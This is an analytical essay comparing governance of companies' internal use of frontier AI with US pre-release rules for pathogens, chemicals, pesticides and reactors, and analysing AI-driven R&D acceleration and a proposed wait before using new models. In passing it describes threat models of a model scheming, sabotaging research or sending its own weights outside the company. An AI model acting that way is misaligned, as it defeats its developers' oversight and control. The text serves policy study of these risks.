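# Internal use of frontier AI compared with hazardous research before market release

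## What do the older rules control, and what is internal AI use?

Internal use of frontier AI, or internal deployment, is a company's use of an AI system it developed, whether or not outsiders can also use it. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models; some laws define the class by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers sometimes work with such a model for months before selling access to it as a product.

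Governments already regulate the period before market release in other fields. In the United States, a laboratory that keeps plague bacteria, a company that synthesises a new chemical, a manufacturer that tests an insecticide and the operator of a research reactor can have legal duties before any sale. Several authors have proposed these older regimes as models for AI. How well the comparison holds depends on details that short summaries tend to omit, such as what triggers a duty and who is exempt.

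### Models at work before release

Training gives a company a set of weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe frontier AI as general-purpose systems that can perform a wide range of tasks. They point out that most AI risk-management standards predate such systems and address narrower ones.

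*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an early and detailed account of how companies use these models in-house. The report, by Apollo Research, which evaluates other companies' AI models, defines internal deployment as covering only systems available exclusively to the developer. A wider definition that includes in-house use of released models suits a comparison with research rules better, because a company keeps using a model in its own research after releasing it.

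Coding is the best-documented internal use. In 2024, Google used AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code, and Meta ran a tool called TestGen-LLM on Instagram and Facebook without offering it to anyone else. Models also generate and curate the data that train later models, and they help to design AI chips. Much of this is AI R&D, the research and engineering that produce new AI models. As for experiments, Stix and colleagues could only predict in April 2025 that models would propose machine-learning ideas, write the code to test them, run the tests and merge the results into the company's codebase. By late 2026, models write most of the code at the leading developers and do a growing share of the research.

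Months can pass between a model's first internal use and its release. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and an Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. Both cases are old, and Stix and colleagues found little else on the public record.

Staff may also use a different model from the one customers get. Researchers experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones, so companies keep them from the public. An internal model might have access to large computing clusters, to the code that trains its successor, or even to its own weights and the tools that monitor it. Stix and colleagues infer this possible access from what the work would require, and they acknowledge that no public evidence showed which permissions companies actually grant.

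### Select agents

The US rules for dangerous pathogens start from a list of select agents, the pathogens and toxins that only registered people and sites may hold. The August 2026 version of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005) has 36 entries for organisms and toxins that threaten public health, such as Ebola virus and ricin, and eight for agents that can also threaten animals, such as anthrax. The list also covers genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, and genetically modified versions of the agents. It excludes non-viable samples and small amounts of some toxins. A principal investigator may hold up to 1 milligram of botulinum neurotoxin, or 1,000 milligrams of ricin, without registering.

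A private laboratory that wants to work with plague bacteria goes through these steps:

1. It appoints a responsible official, who must be physically present at the site and who answers for compliance.
2. The US Attorney General carries out a security risk assessment of the laboratory, the official and anyone who owns or controls the laboratory.
3. The laboratory writes three plans. The security plan covers physical security, inventory and information systems. The biosafety plan sets out the hazardous characteristics of each agent and the means of containing it. The incident response plan covers theft, loss and release, along with emergencies such as fires and bomb threats. Officials may inspect the site before they decide.
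4. The government issues a certificate, valid for at most three years. It covers one physical location (a room, a building or a group of buildings), specific agents and specific activities. The laboratory may change none of these without prior approval.
5. Everyone who will have access goes through a personal security risk assessment. Access includes the ability to gain possession of an agent, so a person who could open the freezer needs approval even if they never do.

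The laboratory must then rehearse its plans at least once a year. Plague is in a top tier of agents that require at least three security barriers and continuing checks on the suitability of staff. Guards or police must also be able to respond within 15 minutes, or the barriers must be strong enough to hold until help comes. Smallpox requires four barriers, and anyone with unescorted access needs a Top Secret clearance.

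Some experiments need further government approval even at a registered site. One example is making a select agent resistant to a drug, where that could weaken control of the disease. A registered holder may normally transfer an agent only to another registered holder, under an authorisation that lapses after 30 days. If the government revokes a laboratory's certificate, the laboratory must stop work immediately, secure the material and follow instructions on its disposal.

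Possession of a listed agent triggers these requirements, whether or not the holder plans to sell anything. Approval for the market can even loosen the rules, because some products that contain listed agents become exempt once they are cleared under another law, such as the federal food and drug act.

### New chemicals

The chemical rules cover commercial manufacture, with an exemption for research. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Premanufacture Notification* (1983) defines a new chemical as one that is not on an inventory kept by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A company must notify EPA at least 90 days before it starts manufacturing such a chemical for commercial purposes. Those purposes include gaining an eventual commercial advantage, so a company's own product research counts as commercial.

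A research exemption, a rule that frees research from some of the duties that apply to commercial use, lifts the duty to notify if the company meets three conditions. The company must make the chemical only in small quantities and solely for research and development. A technically qualified person must use the chemical or directly supervise its use. The company must also warn the people who work with the chemical of any health risk it has reason to suspect.

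"Small quantities" means no more than the research reasonably needs, with no numerical limit. To decide whether it must give a warning, the company reviews information it already has, such as reports of bad reactions, suppliers' warnings and existing test data. The exemption does not require it to run new tests. The company may skip the review if all the work takes place in laboratories that handle the chemical with the precautions appropriate for a substance of unknown toxicity.

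No official approves any of this in advance. According to EPA's *Research and Development Exemption for New Chemical Review under TSCA* (the Toxic Substances Control Act), a company does not have to apply for the exemption, but it alone is responsible for proving that it qualifies. It also may not distribute the chemical to consumers. The exemption ends when any amount goes to a commercial purpose other than research, apart from a few cases such as impurities and leftovers that the company burns as fuel.

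These rules do not cover universities, government laboratories or independent non-profit institutes that do non-commercial research. Stix and colleagues mistakenly say that the duty to assess and warn falls on non-commercial research, when it falls on companies. The error matters for AI because a frontier developer is much more like a chemical company, which polices itself, than a university.

A company needs EPA's permission to test-market a new chemical, which means supplying a fixed amount to a limited number of potential customers, for a set period, to see how it would fare against competing products. The company gives EPA all existing data on the chemical's health and environmental effects, along with the maximum quantity it will make, the maximum number of people who will receive the chemical and the maximum number who will be exposed to it during the test. It must show that the test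 poses no unreasonable risk. EPA decides within 45 days and may attach restrictions.

EPA's *Test Marketing Exemption (TME) for New Chemical Review under TSCA* covers two ways companies might blur the categories. A company may make research material and test-marketing material in a single batch if it already has approval for the market test and its records show how much is for each use. EPA also looks closely at anyone who files for test marketing and full manufacture at the same time, in case the market test is only a way to get a 45-day review instead of the ordinary 90-day one.

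### Pesticides and research reactors

Whether a pesticide experiment needs a permit depends largely on its size. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Scope of requirement* (2004) generally demands an experimental use permit for tests of an unregistered pesticide, or of a registered one on a new use, but presumes that certain small tests need none. This exemption covers laboratory and greenhouse tests and, under EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual*, field trials on up to 10 acres of land or one acre of water per pest. Any food crop in these trials must be destroyed or fed only to experimental animals, unless a residue limit or an exemption already covers it. The regulation, as reprinted by the J. J. Keller Compliance Network, also requires that the tester not expect any benefit in pest control, so a grower who sprays a trial plot and also hopes to save the harvest is outside the exemption. Stix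 and colleagues omit all of this and write as though no testing could begin without a permit.

For larger trials, the applicant describes the pest, dose, total amount, sites and dates. The applicant also names every participant, with their qualifications, and the people who own or control the land, and submits the results of its earlier tests for toxicity and environmental harm. The permit usually lasts one or two years. Only participants may receive the product, every container is labeled "For Experimental Use Only", and inspectors may enter the test sites. A final report is due within 180 days after the permit expires.

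Some small tests are exceptions to the acreage rule. A new swimming-pool disinfectant needs a permit for its field test, even though a pool is far smaller than an acre, because people swim in the water. Anyone planning certain small trials of genetically altered or non-native microbes must notify EPA first, so the agency can decide whether to require a permit. Microbes can multiply after release, so the size of the plot is a poor guide to the risk.

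Research reactors get less leeway. Stix and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulated testing reactors, which do not generate commercial power, in largely the same way as power reactors. The operator files a preliminary safety analysis to get a construction permit, then a final safety analysis and a physical security plan to get an operating licence. Once the reactor is running, the operator must report incidents, give certain workers written and practical tests, and admit inspectors.

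### What writers on AI have taken from these rules

The main argument for borrowing from such regimes is that a test just before release comes too late to address dangers that arise while an AI model is still in-house. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* made this argument in January 2025. It was published by METR, which evaluates AI models, often before their release. Many developers' safety frameworks, the published accounts of how they assess and limit severe risks, then centred on pre-release tests. METR observed that such tests suit cars, toys and medical devices, where the main danger is to the customer. A powerful model can endanger people who never use it, even before it is released. Thieves may take its weights, an employee may misuse it, or the model itself may pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or sending its own weights to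 computers outside the company's control.

A company can end the risks of using a model by no longer using it, but someone can steal the weights for as long as the company keeps them. Researchers on dangerous pathogens and developers of nuclear technology must take strong security measures long before anyone deploys the results, and METR wants the same from developers whose models could automate AI R&D or help to build advanced bioweapons. It recommends that developers forecast capabilities before training, test for dangerous ones before widespread internal use, secure the weights, monitor what staff and models do, and publish their policies. It also recommends much stronger protection for whistleblowers. METR would still have developers test models before release, which it considers necessary but not sufficient.

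METR cites no incident, but its argument does not depend on one, because a check cannot prevent harm that happens before it. The argument leaves open how likely such harm is. If developers tested models at the start of internal use, part of the objection would no longer apply, though the risk of theft would remain.

Stix and colleagues looked for precedents in more detail. They reviewed the rules for biological agents and toxins, new chemicals, new pesticides, research reactors, experimental aircraft, new drugs and medical devices. They then picked the fields whose accidents would most resemble the AI accidents they feared, which were severe, far-reaching, fast and hard to undo. They put reactors and aircraft in an appendix, reasoning that accidents in those fields tend to be more local. Finally, they narrowed the choice to cases where people may use a product before its release under a regulator's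 oversight.

Under the older rules, governments commonly oversee possession, research or test marketing before a product's release. They usually require a permit or licence, which applicants get by documenting that what they plan to do is safe. The permit then limits what its holder may do.

Some of this pattern follows from the selection, since a field with no oversight before release could not have made the final list. The pattern closely fits the rules for select agents, reactors and test marketing, but it fits others much less well. A company needs no permit to study a new chemical in small quantities or run a ten-acre pesticide trial, and it does not have to show anyone its reasoning. More accurately, US law requires advance approval where the danger is plain from the start, where the experiment is large, or where outsiders will come into contact with the product. Elsewhere it sets conditions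 and relies on researchers to follow them.

Stix and colleagues base some of their recommendations on the older rules. They want developers to extend their safety frameworks to internal use and to test models before that use begins, above all for scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals the developer did not intend. Developers would also write usage policies that specify who may use a model and for what, modelled on the cap on recipients in test marketing. An internal team would run the tests, and a board, ideally of independent experts, would decide whether internal use may go ahead. Cleared staff and selected government agencies would see the results. Companies and governments would prepare disaster plans together, modelled on the incident response plans for select agents.

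The authors did not borrow the permit requirement from the older rules. A laboratory must satisfy the government before its first vial of plague bacteria arrives, whereas under the proposal the duties fall to the companies themselves, and a company need do nothing until a trigger condition is met. The authors present this as a limit on the scope of their proposal, not as the best final arrangement. They judged that no governance of internal use existed when they wrote, although they read several AI laws as broad enough to cover it.

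### Five facts the older rules rely on

The older rules vary considerably in strictness, but they depend on the same few facts about the things they govern. Frontier models differ from those things in each of these respects.

EPA has 90 days to review a new chemical and 45 to review a market test. Pesticide permits run for a year or two, and a select agent certificate can last for three. These periods are workable because the hazard stays much the same in the meantime. Microbes can multiply and spread through a field, but they can't do research. A frontier model can write code and prepare data for its successor, so using one model helps developers build the next one faster.

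The items regulated by the older rules also have a physical location. A select agent certificate covers one site, and the laboratory keeps an inventory that will reveal a missing vial. Pesticide trials take place at a specific address on a specific acreage, and a reactor stays where it was built. Model weights, by contrast, can be stolen by copying them, which leaves the original in place, and the copy will run wherever there are enough computers.

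Applicants can usually describe what might go wrong. The biosafety plan lists the hazards of each agent, the pesticide applicant reports known toxicity, and the rules on restricted experiments specify the worrying result, such as drug resistance, before anyone has produced it. The chemical rules allow for the most uncertainty because they cover substances of unknown toxicity, but even then the chemist knows to guard against exposure. A frontier model's hazards can appear without anyone planning them, and developers may learn what the model can do only by using it. Ziosi and colleagues note that its capabilities depend on the prompts, tools and other systems around it.

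Under the older rules, duties begin at a point that researchers can look up or measure, such as a name on a list, a chemical's absence from the inventory, a milligram of toxin, or ten acres. Even the loose phrase "small quantities" refers to a substance that can be weighed, and a company divides one batch between research and a market test by weight. No physical material marks the point at which regulation of an AI model should start, and the same model weights can be used for an experiment in the morning and routine business in the afternoon.

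Finally, the older rules often make it possible to identify the people in danger. Chemical companies warn the staff who handle a substance and state how many people a market test will expose. Pesticide permits name the participants and the landholders. An escaped pathogen can spread far beyond the laboratory, but it starts from a known building, and the laboratory's incident plan must already include coordination with local emergency responders. A stolen or uncontrolled model may endanger people anywhere. METR adds that if the company developed the model in secret, it has exposed those people to the risk without their knowledge or consent.

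## How much does using a model speed up the building of the next one?

A frontier developer's newest model helps build its replacement, which then does the same work better, so each improvement helps produce the next. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for the extreme case, in which an AI system designs and builds its successor without people. The company said in June 2026 that it had not reached that point. But this process can speed up research long before then, and if it does, the timetables of the older regimes for hazardous research no longer fit.

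### The loop inside one company

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Claude took over much of the engineering first. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

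The research results are more mixed. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. However, that task has a fixed goal and a clear score. To test judgement, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had chosen an unhelpful direction and asked models to suggest the next step. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had done badly, these figures show that the models are improving but not that they have better judgement than researchers.

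Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, gives a broader measure. Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, Claude investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude graded the degree of automation. The rise is too steep to be an accident of grading, but the exact share depends on one model's grading of another's work.

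### From faster staff to faster progress

Engineers who produce eight times as much code do not make AI progress eight times as fast. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold count almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, on a strong reading of that answer, Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI or to have staff who worked four times as fast without it, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post considers this very unlikely.

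Self-reports are a weak guide to how much AI speeds up work. When METR (2026) surveyed users of AI tools, the median respondent said they worked three times as fast, but that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. In an earlier METR experiment, software developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, used a standard economic model to estimate the effect of extra code on progress. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI multiplies their code by eight while leaving everything else unchanged, their total output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. This estimate barely changes if coding and other work are better or worse substitutes for each other than in the model. If the AI code is padded, so that 1.8 lines do the job of one human line,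 the estimate falls to about 2.

Research also needs computing power for experiments, which AI assistance does not supply. Kwa uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of AI R&D equals the speed of labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by the amount of computing power to the power 0.45. With computing power held constant, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make AI R&D only 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the speed of AI R&D would require them to be 3.5 times as productive. This would explain how staff could feel several times faster in April 2026 while Anthropic said that its overall progress was "well short of" an AI-driven doubling.

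### What METR found at Anthropic

The best measurement of the whole effect comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Their effort amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on training compute, headcount, staff surveys, AI usage, and the benchmark scores (results on standard tests of ability) of released and unreleased models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take part of the conclusion on trust.

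METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called the uncertainty high and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work may have sped up less.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. METR estimated that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects the noise in one way of doing the analysis, and other reasonable choices gave ratios from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid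 slowdown calls*, quote METR's plainer summary that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025.

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the lower ratio a poor estimate for Anthropic. METR did not determine which explanation is right. The lower ratio is a good reason not to apply Anthropic's figure to the whole industry.

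The estimate of acceleration also depends on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A regulator who sees models only on release would therefore learn of an acceleration late.

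METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If that 80% is a share of the extra speed, AI alone would have taken Anthropic to about 1.8 times its former rate. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

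These figures are less reliable than the older regimes' measurements of toxicity or acreage, and they may not improve. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. METR's evaluations of public models suggest a similar problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. Even so, an acceleration by a factor of between 1.3 and 3 is more likely than none, and even the lower end would matter for rules based on calendar time.

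### What the company had said in August

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026 (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026), the company crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI R&D, and AI automation is a plausible cause.

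In the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic said that AI had greatly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

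METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, and judged that the public report understated the acceleration under way. By early November Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met it.

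The gap between 1.97 and 2 is trivial compared with a range of 1.1 to 2.9. Nobody can measure acceleration precisely enough to tell which side of 2 a company is on, so a duty that starts at exactly 2 depends heavily on the judgement of whoever measures it, which in August was the company. A safer rule would start the duty once a doubling is plausible, and Anthropic's private report would have met that test.

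The threshold at least counts acceleration short of full automation, an area where the previous edition was weak. METR (2026) reviewed the February risk report and agreed that the risk from models at the time was very low, but did not think Anthropic's evidence established this. It found that the staff survey was small and poorly framed, and that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating all of it.

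### Ninety days at double speed

As research speeds up, more progress happens between reviews held at a fixed interval. Multiplying the length of the interval by the acceleration gives the equivalent time at the former rate, so at double speed, 90 days contain what used to be 180 days of progress. The table applies this calculation to three periods from the older regimes, using METR's central estimate, the two ends of its plausible range and the figure for all developers.

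| Acceleration | 45 days (EPA review of a market test) | 90 days (EPA review of a new chemical) | 3 years (select agent certificate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 59 days | 117 days | 3.9 years |
| 1.4 | 63 days | 126 days | 4.2 years |
| 2 | 90 days | 180 days | 6 years |
| 3 | 135 days | 270 days | 9 years |

If development doubled in speed, a reviewer who used to visit every 90 days would have to visit every 45 days to see no more change between visits than before, or every 30 days if it tripled. This calculation assumes a constant speedup. If the speedup rose steadily from 2 to 3 times over 90 days, those 90 days would contain 225 days of progress at the old rate.

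These figures measure progress on benchmarks in days, and danger need not grow at the same rate. Six months of progress at the earlier pace might add no new hazard, or it might make a model capable of helping an amateur make a weapon. A reviewer cannot tell in advance which will happen. Between Anthropic's risk reports of February and August 2026, the share of the company's AI R&D led by Claude rose from less than 1% to 26%. Anyone relying on the February report in July therefore had an outdated description of the research process.

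The obvious fix is to tie reviews to progress instead of the calendar, so that a new review is due after a set gain on an agreed index, or whenever a more capable model is ready for internal use. A company would then face more reviews each year as its research sped up. Reviewers would have to handle the extra reviews with the same staff or use AI to help, and the index would need replacing whenever models scored close to its maximum.

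### Why delay costs more here

Under the older regimes, applicants mostly lose sales when reviews are slow. A chemical company waits up to 90 days to begin commercial manufacture, but its chemists may keep studying the substance under the research exemption. The select agent rules do delay research, since a laboratory cannot start work on plague until it has its certificate, but a three-month wait delays that work by no more than three months.

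If regulators review a frontier model only before release, the company loses some revenue but can keep using the model in-house. Reviewing it before internal use also delays the next model, because researchers lose a tool they would use to build it.

Suppose two rival companies each finish a model that would raise their research speed from 1.5 to 2 times what it would be without AI. One starts using its model at once, while the other holds its model back for 90 days to test it. Over those 90 days, the cautious company makes as much progress as it would in 135 days without AI, and its rival makes 180 days' worth. That leaves the cautious company behind by 45 days of work at the pace without AI. Its rival will probably also finish the next model sooner, which would widen the gap.

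In 2025, Stix and colleagues wrote that automated AI R&D could create a "winner takes all" dynamic in which the companies furthest ahead are best able to pull further ahead. They also expected companies to cut back on releasing their best models to protect such a lead. Rules that take effect at release would then cover fewer of those models.

Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 suggests that the rivalry is real. The company said its redactions to METR's assessment were meant to remove information that could accelerate other developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and that the industry must slow down. He committed Anthropic on its own to admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors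 with continuing access to its models, staff and records. But he wanted companies to limit the pace of progress together, with government support where the law prevented this. Rivalry would also be a problem for a waiting period, which would bar developers from using a new model to build more capable ones for a set time after training.

### Partial parallels

Some regulated hazards help in developing their successors. Engineers put samples of fuel and structural metal into a test reactor, where intense radiation can age them in months as much as a power reactor would in years. They use the results to qualify materials for later reactors, which shortens those reactors' development. But a test reactor supplies only data. People still have to design the new plant, obtain a licence and spend years building it, and the finished power station is no better than the old test reactor at testing materials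 for the next one. Because the benefit does not compound from one reactor to the next, regulators can keep their ordinary timetable.

Work on pathogens has a closer equivalent in serial passage, in which researchers grow a virus in one animal, take a sample and use it to infect the next. Each round starts from the product of the last, and the virus may become better adapted to its host. Repetition can therefore make the virus more dangerous, which is a reason to approve the planned series of experiments in advance and not just the starting material. The same reasoning applies to AI. But the virus does not choose the samples or improve the laboratory's methods, so earlier rounds do not make later ones faster.

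Computers are the closest parallel to using one AI model to build the next, since engineers have long used each generation of computers to design the chips for the next. Regulators can copy little from this case, because ordinary computers were not a hazard that needed licensing before sale.

### What could slow the loop

AI assistance adds labour, which is only one of the things that progress depends on. A model's capability depends on its training compute and on better methods, which make each unit of compute go further. Cotra calculates how much faster methods would have to improve for the overall rate of progress to double. If compute accounted for half of the earlier progress and its growth has not changed, progress from better methods must become three times as fast. On more detailed assumptions, she estimates that it must become two to three times as fast.

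Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, finding methods two to three times faster requires labour to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore roughly estimates that labour would need to be about ten times faster by now, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report. Her figure is higher than Kwa's 3.5 mainly because she treats training compute as a separate source of progress that AI assistance does not affect.

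On this account, ten times the labour produces only twice the progress, so returns diminish steeply. Keeping up the new pace would require AI to help more and more each year. If models stopped getting better at research, progress would gradually slow towards its old rate. Anthropic lists the supply of chips, electricity and computing power among the things that could hold AI back, and it acknowledges that research judgement might not improve with scale.

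The evidence from 2026 does not show these limits taking hold yet. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Some informed forecasts had also been too low. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Kwa observes that computing power also triples every year, which by Greenblatt's formula would multiply the inputs to research by about 1.6 annually even if AI gave no further help. Such limits are a good reason to doubt predictions of an explosion within months, but they do little to keep a 90-day review workable, because a doubling of the pace of progress is enough to disrupt it.

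### The safety research that also speeds up

Internal use also helps AI safety researchers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined work, at a computing cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

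Holding a model back therefore does some harm to safety. Amodei calls existing models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. A rule that kept safety teams from using the newest model would deprive them of this insight. A rule that gave them access before capability researchers would preserve much of it, provided that someone could tell the two kinds of work apart.

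Whether safety research keeps pace depends partly on how much of it companies do. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI R&D in one week. Anthropic points out that safety research often needs less computing power than training frontier models does, so the share understates the effort.

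The answer also depends on which safety problems AI can help solve. The agents did well on a problem with a clear score, and METR measured the doubling on tasks of the same type. Work on finding out whether a model hides its intentions is harder to grade, so AI may speed it up less than it speeds up the training of stronger models. People also still have to do some of the checking, and they read no faster than before. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if Claude writes code faster than the company's engineers can review it. A company in a race would then have a strong reason to review less.

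## Would a compulsory wait before using a new model work?

The law, rather than the company, could set how long that checking takes. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposed a federal speed limit on AI that improves AI. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to build more capable ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Amodei also announced that Anthropic would try a 14-day wait itself.

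### What a company could and could not do

Amodei thinks no company should let a model build its successor without human involvement. He offers the waiting period as a principled line between that extreme and the routine help models already give. Companies could keep automating their research, but only with models whose waiting period had ended.

The legal version would cover a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", and only companies at or near the frontier would have to comply, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Anthropic's trial covers each model that advances the frontier. For 14 days after training, the company will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though staff may use it for safety and security work. Neither version stops a company from selling the model or using it for ordinary office work during the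 wait.

Anthropic announced two other delays at the same time. It postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better misuse classifiers, which detect and block harmful requests. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Amodei called the 14-day wait an experiment that might be extended. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) cites pressure from competitors and investors as the reason the wait is 14 days rather than the recommended 60 to 90. Anthropic had listed its shares earlier that month.

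### How a wait differs from approval before sale

EPA's 90-day review of a new chemical delays commercial manufacture but not research. Under Amodei's rule, an AI company could sell its new model throughout the wait but could not use it for capability research until the wait ended.

Approval also requires someone to judge whether a product is safe enough, which is hard to do for frontier models. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) criticises schemes in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape control. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would fall back on unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to say yes. Companies would then carry on as before, with the auditors' approval. A fixed wait avoids this problem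 because the regulator only has to check that the required time has passed.

A fixed wait ends on schedule whatever the tests have found, so Amodei would also give the government power to block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Using this power would require the difficult judgement that a fixed wait avoids, but only for models that someone has reason to stop. In Anthropic's own trial, the company decides what to do about a bad result.

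### How much time a wait buys

Suppose the next model would take D days to develop if researchers kept using the old one, and the new model makes their work s times as fast. Without a wait, development takes D/s days. With a wait of w days, where w is no longer than D, researchers do w days of work at the old speed. The remaining D − w days of work then take (D − w)/s days. The total is longer than before by

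w(1 − 1/s) days.

If D is 120 and s is 1.5, development takes 80 days without a wait. A 14-day wait adds about 5 days, a 60-day wait adds 20 and a 90-day wait adds 30. Only a third of the wait becomes delay, because researchers keep working with the old model in the meantime. The result depends heavily on how much better the new model is:

| Speed with the new model (s) | Development without a wait | Added by 14 days | Added by 60 days | Added by 90 days |
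|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 100 days | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 1.5 | 80 days | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 | 60 days | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

Here s compares a new model with the one before it. METR estimated a doubling at Anthropic, but that built up over several models, so a single new model probably contributes much less than a factor of 2.

The formula overstates the delay in some ways. Researchers could use the wait for tasks where the new model would help least, and some stages, such as a long training run, may take about the same time whichever model assists. In another way the formula understates the delay, because it covers only one model and each late model makes its successors late too. If development became so fast that D fell below w, a company would finish the next model before it could use the current one. Its research would then always depend on models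 at least w days old, however good its newest model was. Amodei has this braking effect in mind when he compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

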